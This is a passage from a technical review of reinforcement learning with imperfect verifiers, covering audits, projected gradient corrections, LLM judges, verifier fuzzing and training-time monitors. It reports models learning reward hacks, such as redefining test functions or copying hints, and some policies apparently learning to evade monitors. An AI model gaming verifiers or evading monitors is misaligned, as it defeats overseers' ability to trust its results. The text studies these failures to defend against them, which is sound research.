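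Poor coverage makes the problem worse because the model's errors are larger on unfamiliar actions. Suppose the model correctly predicts that a familiar action is worth 1. Unfamiliar actions are worth 0, but their predictions have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. At least one unfamiliar action then looks better than the familiar one 17% of the time with 8 unfamiliar candidates and 77% of the time with 64. The effect was milder in Kim and colleagues' results, where regret at low coverage levelled off instead of rising sharply, perhaps because the planner's choices were already poor with 16 candidates.

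To decide which remedy to use, Kim and colleagues calculate a certificate for each decision. The certificate is the predicted advantage of the planner's choice over an alternative, minus an allowance that grows with the model's measured error and with how poorly the data cover the actions involved. The 22% of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Selecting the same share by image accuracy picked worse decisions, with an average regret of 0.49 compared with 0.26 for the others. A model can therefore predict more accurate images without supporting better decisions, so studies that measure only the images call for caution.

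### What wider collection leaves unsolved

Safety limits also leave gaps in the training data. Yin and colleagues restrict the robot to a conservative workspace and prevent drastic movements, so the model gets no data on what happens beyond those limits. A policy trained in the model could learn behavior that the model wrongly predicts will succeed there, unless the policy obeys the same limits. Collecting rollouts in simulation avoids the physical danger, but the data are only as accurate as the simulator.

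Failed rollouts also need correct labels. A camera records what happened after a bad grasp, but a person or program still has to judge whether the task succeeded. Qu and colleagues had to estimate how promising each situation was as well. They used the expert's estimate instead of the rewards the weak drivers went on to receive, because those rewards would have made a recoverable situation look hopeless when a weak driver failed to recover.

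A model that predicts collisions from recorded data can wrongly learn that braking raises the risk, even when the labels are accurate, because drivers brake hard when they are in danger. Qu and colleagues penalise the model when adding braking increases its predicted risk. On a second benchmark, the other cars replayed recorded movements and couldn't react, so slowing down could cause a rear-end collision. The researchers therefore dropped the penalty during online training there.

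Finally, a planner that predicts movement correctly can still fail because its reward predictor is wrong. Qu and colleagues tested this by updating only the part of SAFER that predicts how the scene will change. Vehicle collisions fell from 28.3 to 22.7 per 100 km, but pedestrian collisions rose from 12.7 to 14.7, and the driving score's 0.02 increase was not significant. When they also updated the parts that predict reward and collision risk, pedestrian collisions fell to 8.8 and the score rose by 0.07.

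The updated risk predictor still missed most of the final system's crashes. One second before impact, the original version had put the chance of a crash above 50% in at least 95% of the recorded collisions in the training data. The updated version reached 50% within the last 1.6 seconds in only 4% of the final system's vehicle collisions and 5% of its pedestrian collisions. Some of this drop is expected because the planner avoids actions that the predictor flags, which leaves mostly crashes that the predictor missed.

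## Better verification and where to spend it

When a verifier accepts a wrong answer during training, the answer gets the same reward as a right one, so the reward doesn't reveal the error. By contrast, a robot that drives into a locked door learns that the door is locked, because the real environment supplies the correct outcome. Finding a verifier's errors takes information from another source, such as a person, a stronger model or a better test, and getting it uses money or computing time that could have gone to more rollouts.

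### What the training record can't reveal

In the first section's coding example, each of the three test lists ends with its largest number, so the tests fit both "return the largest number" and "return the last number". The program that compares every element and the program that returns the last element both pass, but each is correct for only one of these tasks. Someone who could see every program, reward and update, but didn't know which task the designer intended, couldn't tell which program was the exploit.

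Moya and colleagues turn this idea into a proof, using the same two-world argument as in their result on regularisation. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response. Let R be its verdict on a response and c₁ the response's true correctness, each either 0 or 1. They then define a second possible truth:

c₂ = R − c₁.

Rejected responses are wrong in both worlds, while each accepted response is correct in exactly one. Given the same random choices, training samples the same responses, produces the same rewards and makes the same updates in both. The two training records are therefore identical, as is any gradient or probability calculated from them.

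Any rule that labels accepted responses from the record must therefore give the same labels in both worlds. For a given response, the rule's error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Knowing that some hacks exist doesn't help, because both worlds can contain them. Detecting whether any hacks exist is just as hard. The record would look the same if every accepted response were correct, so an alarm based on it would sound equally often with or without hacks.

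The proof rules out a guarantee that holds whatever the truth is, but a monitor can still work on a particular task. Anyone who reads the prompt "return the largest number" can see that the last-element program is wrong because they understand the task, and the verifier's rewards don't contain that understanding.

### Projected audit correction

An audit supplies the missing information by checking whether an accepted response is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to change the direction of training, in four steps:

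1. Sample some responses and let the verifier score them. From the rewards, estimate g, the direction of parameter change that raises the acceptance rate fastest.
2. Audit some of the accepted responses. From those that turn out to be wrong, estimate h, the direction that raises the probability of hacks fastest.
3. Remove the part of h that points along g. This leaves v = h − (g·h/‖g‖²)·g.
4. Take the ordinary training step and subtract λv, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

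Step 3 is the projection. Because v is at right angles to g, subtracting v doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate grows at that moment. Accepted responses are either correct or hacks, so any probability the correction takes from hacks goes to correct responses.

For example, suppose the policy has two parameters, with g = (1, 0) and h = (0.6, 0.8), so v = (0, 0.8). The table gives the rates of change for λ = 1.

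| Update | Hacks | Correct responses | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| g (ordinary training) | +0.60 | +0.40 | +1.00 |
| g − h (no projection) | −0.40 | +0.80 | +0.40 |
| g − v (with projection) | −0.04 | +1.04 | +1.00 |

The unprojected correction removes hacks faster here but loses more than half of the growth in acceptance. In other cases it can also reduce correct responses, because correct responses and hacks share parameters.

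The guarantee has several conditions. The verifier must not reject correct responses, the audits must cover every hack that the policy produces, and h must differ enough from g for the projection to leave something to subtract. If these hold throughout training, the hacked share of accepted responses after time t is at most

e^(−λκt) · (starting share) + D/(4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκt)),

where κ measures how effectively the correction acts on hacks and D is the strongest pressure towards them from the verifier's reward. With λκ = 1 and D = 0.4, a hacked share of 50% falls towards 10% or lower. Doubling λ halves that limit.

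Auditing every accepted response is usually impractical. If each one is audited with a known probability ρ, counting each discovered hack 1/ρ times gives the right h on average. At ρ = 0.25, each discovered hack counts four times, which makes the estimate noisier, and an individual update may move the policy in the wrong direction.

Moya and colleagues first tested the method on contextual bandits, which are tasks with a single choice per prompt. Each of eight prompts had 16 correct responses, 16 hacks and 16 responses that the verifier rejected. With a small neural network as the policy, ordinary training made hacks more common. The unprojected correction at first reduced both hacks and correct responses, while the projected one reduced hacks and increased correct responses. Many hacks remained when the audits covered only a small share of them.

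They then trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the 12-digit answer. Each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong somewhere earlier, so the model could earn the reward by copying it. Fine-tuning had already taught the model to hack in 39% of responses. Each run of GRPO used 320 responses, and the table gives averages over five runs.

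| Training | Share of accepted responses audited | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | all | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction | a quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Unprojected correction | all | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Unprojected correction | a quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

The audits accounted for nearly all of the benefit. Projection mainly made learning faster. After five rounds with full auditing, the model was correct 85.0% of the time with projection and 65.6% without it. The task suited auditing because hacks were common from the start and every audit gave the right answer.

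### How many audits it takes to find an exploit

The rarer exploits are, the more audits it takes to find one. If a fraction f of accepted rollouts are exploits, a 95% chance of finding at least one takes ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) random audits, or roughly 3/f when f is small. The same formula gives the number of samples needed to draw a rare response.

| Exploits among accepted rollouts | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one |
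|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

One example may be enough to repair a test suite, but estimating h requires more examples. When h is 1%, 299 audits find only about three exploits on average.

The timing of audits also matters. If an exploit makes up 0.1% of accepted rollouts early in training, 300 audits at that point will miss it 74% of the time, and it may spread afterwards. With 30 audits at every step, the chance of finding it in a given step rises from 3% to 96% as the exploit grows from 0.1% to 10% of accepted rollouts. Continuous auditing can therefore catch an exploit while it is still spreading, even if it misses the first examples.

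Developers can also focus audits on the prompts where exploits are most likely. Suppose hard prompts supply 20% of accepted rollouts but 90% of the exploits. If 1% of all accepted rollouts are exploits, then 4.5% of those on hard prompts are, and auditing 66 of these at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one exploit.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a similar concentration in logic puzzles with 20 levels of difficulty. Across all models, they counted 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. One small model, GPT-5 nano, produced about three quarters of the total, but the other models' shortcuts were even more concentrated on the harder levels. Models also solved fewer of the hard puzzles without shortcuts, so shortcuts made up a still larger share of the accepted answers there.

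Auditing only a suspicious kind of response can save even more checks. Suppose 2% of accepted rollouts assert that their answer is right without supporting it, and half of these are wrong. These errors make up 1% of all accepted rollouts, so an auditor sampling at random needs 299 checks for a 95% chance of finding one, while an auditor sampling only the bare assertions needs five. Exposure is a good guide to which patterns to examine first.

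Targeted audits can miss exploits that nobody expected. Hard prompts aren't always the riskiest, since Prime Intellect saw a hidden bonus spread faster on very easy tasks than on moderate ones. It therefore makes sense to keep some audits random and give every accepted response at least a small chance of selection. Moya and colleagues' method for estimating h also requires that chance, because it can't correct for responses that could never be audited.

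### Stronger judges

When the verifier is a language model, the simplest improvement is to use a better one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric of criteria for a good answer. GPT-4o-mini graded answers against the rubrics in some runs, and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B did so in others.

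Three frontier models served as a reference panel. When grading the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, judged against the panel's majority verdict. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%, respectively.

During training, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had started to credit since the previous checkpoint. The table gives the share of these that all three panel members rejected.

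| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The weaker judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits, but both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. For example, they credited answers that met only part of a criterion, or inferred claims that the answers never made. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. Each setting had only one training run, though larger policies trained with the weaker judge showed the same pattern.

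A better judge can't fix an incomplete rubric. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the answers of the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out.

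Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training that uses fewer resources. They gave the policy the rubric, sampled ten answers per question, and measured how much less likely the policy was to give those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In each run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weaker judge's score kept rising. This is compatible with the limit on training records, because the policy's response to the rubric provides information that the judge's verdicts don't contain.

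### Equivalent tasks and larger test suites

A verifier can also test whether an answer still works when the task changes in a way that shouldn't matter. Each puzzle in Helff and colleagues' study describes some trains and asks for a rule that picks out the eastbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The ordinary checker tests only whether an answer labels the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. A stricter checker renames every train and car, keeps their colours and other properties, and tests the answer again, so that a list of the old names fails while a real rule still passes.

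The researchers trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, changing only the checker that supplied the reward. When the ordinary checker supplied it, that checker's scores and the stricter checker's scores diverged around step 250 and were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale by the end. When the stricter checker supplied the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

They also varied how much reasoning GPT-5 mini did before answering. On 1,000 puzzles, the number of shortcuts that exploited the checker's mistakes rose from 0 at low effort to 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. The share of the hardest puzzles that it solved with a real rule also rose, from 8% at low effort to 44% at high effort.

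The same approach would catch the last-element program, since reversing a list doesn't change its largest number. But it requires a change that preserves the right answer and breaks the exploit, and such a change may be hard to find. For example, renaming the features in an access-control policy would not expose an explanation that pads its answer by citing all of them.

Adding more tests is another option. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered models' measured success rates by up to 28.9%. But new tests can introduce errors. In one study Gupta and Joshi review, 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution. More tests may also help little in training if the original suite's mistakes have nothing in common, as in Zhang's experiment with leaky tests.

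### Fuzzing a verifier before training

Fuzzing finds bugs in a program by giving it many awkward inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to verifiers. The method generates many kinds of wrong answers, runs them through a candidate verifier and a stricter one, and collects those that only the candidate accepts. Someone can then inspect these cases, add a check and repeat the test on new variations.

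Ray planted common bugs in small verifiers for arithmetic, code and tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. The table shows how the share of wrong answers accepted fell as Ray added checks to two of these verifiers.

| Verifier | Latest check added | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | none (takes the first number in the response) | 83% |
| Arithmetic | response must mark its final answer | 23% |
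| Arithmetic | final answers must not contradict each other | 23% |
| Arithmetic | number must match closely | 0% |
| Code | none (accepts printed output) | 55% |
| Code | function must return the right value | 26% |
| Code | program must pass hidden tests | 0% |

A simple learner that chose among fixed answer templates earned an average reward of 0.97 when trained on the verifier with the arithmetic bugs, but the stricter verifier accepted only 17% of its answers. When trained on the stricter verifier, the learner got about 91% right.

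Ray also tested existing open-source checkers. The mathematics library math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong cases, all of which mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer. Whether these count as errors depends on the format the designer requires. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76% of all responses, compared with 90% for math-verify. A third checker rejected all 80 faulty tool calls only because it couldn't parse any of them. A low false positive rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the share of responses the verifier can parse.

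Fuzzing takes little compute because it doesn't involve training a language model. For the same reason, it measures only how often a verifier accepts an error, not how often a policy would produce it. It also covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to generate.

### Learning only from rejections

Some verifiers are reliable when they reject a response but not when they accept one. For example, a program that fails a valid test is wrong, but one that passes may still fail on other inputs. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on three collections of coding problems and found that 21% to 65% of its programs that passed the public tests were wrong. When the model checked its own solutions to olympiad problems, 96% of the solutions it rejected were wrong, but so were 46% of those it accepted.

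Negative-only policy optimisation (NOPO) lowers the probability of rejected responses and never directly raises that of accepted ones. But lowering one response's probability doesn't determine which others become more likely. If all 16 responses in a group fail, lowering their probabilities may just make other failing responses more likely.

NOPO therefore multiplies each group's update by the share of its responses that passed. A group with no passes has no effect, one with 4 passes out of 16 gets a weight of 0.25, and one with 12 gets 0.75. The push on each rejected response also weakens as that response becomes rarer than it was under a reference policy. It is proportional to

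2 / (1 + (π_ref/π)^β),

where π and π_ref are the response's probabilities under the current and reference policies. With β = 1, this factor is 1 when the two are equal and 0.18 once the response is a tenth as likely as before.

NOPO doesn't control where the freed probability goes. It acts mainly on prompts where the policy already produces some answers that might be right, and it relies on those answers gaining the freed probability. Suppose a policy gives correct answers 20% of the time, an exploit that the verifier accepts 5% of the time, and rejected answers 75% of the time. If the freed probability spreads over the remaining answers in proportion to their current probabilities, removing every rejected answer leaves 80% correct answers and 20% exploits. The exploit and the correct answers both become four times as common, so their ratio stays the same.

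The next table shows the share of CodeContests problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in a given number of attempts.

| Attempts | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 33.5% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO is much better for someone who wants a single answer, while NOPO preserves more variety. But getting one good answer from 512 attempts requires a reliable way to choose among them, which a developer with a one-sided verifier lacks. NOPO also needs a verifier that catches enough mistakes. On the olympiad problems, self-checking caught only 9% to 13% of wrong solutions, and GRPO did slightly better than NOPO with the larger of two models.

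### Penalising or discarding flagged rollouts

Developers can also run a monitor during training to flag rollouts suspected of reward hacking. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compared penalties, which reduce a flagged rollout's reward, with screening, which excludes the rollout from the update.

They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with the loophole that Deng and colleagues also studied, in which a model can redefine the function that tests its solution. The model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses before training. After 200 steps without a monitor, it hacked in 79% of test responses. With three runs per setting, the monitors gave these results:

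- An exact monitor almost eliminated hacking. The rate was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening, and the models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.
- With 10% of the exact monitor's labels flipped at random, one of the three penalty runs learned to hack.
- A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was about 80% accurate during the penalty runs. None of those runs learned to hack, but one screening run did.
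- A language-model judge was only about 50% accurate, although it caught most hacks. Penalties still gave some protection, but two of the three screening runs learned to hack.

Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Screening harmed coding ability less than the penalty did. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). Less accurate monitors led to worse coding with either method because they also penalised or discarded honest solutions.

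Penalties probably prevented more hacking because they discourage it, while screening only removes the examples the monitor catches. If the monitor flags most of a batch, the few hacks it misses can make up most of the remaining examples.

A penalty also has to be large enough that hacks earn less on average than honest failures. In these runs, a correct solution or a successful hack earned 3.5 and an honest failure earned 0.5. With a monitor that caught 90% of hacks and subtracted 3 for each one caught, hacks still earned 0.8 on average. A penalty of 4 would have reduced the average to −0.1.

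False alarms raise the required penalty, because honest failures lose reward too. If the monitor flags a share r of hacks and a share f of honest responses, hacks earn less than honest failures only when the penalty exceeds 3/(r − f), where r − f is the monitor's own Youden index. The threshold is 3.75 for a monitor that classifies 90% of each group correctly, and 7.5 for one that classifies 70% correctly.

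This calculation doesn't fully predict the results. The penalty of 3 was too small for both of the randomly corrupted monitors, yet hacking rose above 20% in only one run, which used the 90% monitor. Three runs per setting leave a lot to chance, and a weak advantage may take longer than 200 steps to have an effect.

Some policies may also have learned to avoid detection. In runs where the policy learned to hack, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the first and last ten steps, while in the other runs it changed little or improved. Wong and colleagues found changes in the responses that could explain the drop, but had too few runs to establish the cause. A monitor that performs well before training therefore needs new audits as the policy changes.

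### Another rollout or another check

No experiment discussed here varies how a fixed budget is split between rollouts and checks, so the best split is unknown. But the evidence suggests when each is likely to be more useful.

Extra rollouts are valuable when the policy rarely finds a correct solution. They can also make up for random verifier errors, but not for repeated ones. Additional checks therefore become more valuable once the policy has found an exploit that works on many prompts.

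The ceiling on repeated sampling gives a simple example. The policy is again correct 1% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct response and 5% of wrong ones. A second check uses as much of the budget as a rollout, accepts every correct response and rejects 90% of the wrong responses that the verifier accepted. The table compares using the whole budget for rollouts with splitting it evenly between rollouts and a second check of each one.

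| Budget, in rollouts | Correct result with rollouts only | Correct result with half spent on second checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 5% |
| 20 | 12% | 9% |
| 40 | 15% | 17% |
| 200 | 17% | 52% |

As the budget grows, the main problem shifts from finding a correct response to telling correct responses from incorrect ones that the verifier accepts. The example understates the value of checking, because only responses that pass the first check need a second one.

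In training, the first audits can improve accuracy far more than later ones. In Moya and colleagues' digit task, an average of 72 audits raised final accuracy from 2.2% to 95.2%, and about 220 more raised it by only another 2 percentage points. All of these runs used 320 rollouts, so the result doesn't show what extra rollouts would have achieved. A rarer exploit would have needed more audits.

Wong and colleagues' compute figures allow a more direct comparison. An ordinary run took about three hours on four GPUs, and one with the probe about 3.5 hours on five. The probe increased GPU time by about 45%, which could have gone to roughly 45% more rollouts instead. Those rollouts probably wouldn't have helped, since every run without a monitor learned to hack, and Deng and colleagues found that larger groups could make hacking start earlier in the same setting. None of the three runs with the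 probe and a penalty learned to hack.

A second check is worth paying for only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges provide about as much information as two independent ones, because their errors overlap. After two or three judges, the money may be better spent on hidden tests, an equivalent version of the task or a human audit.
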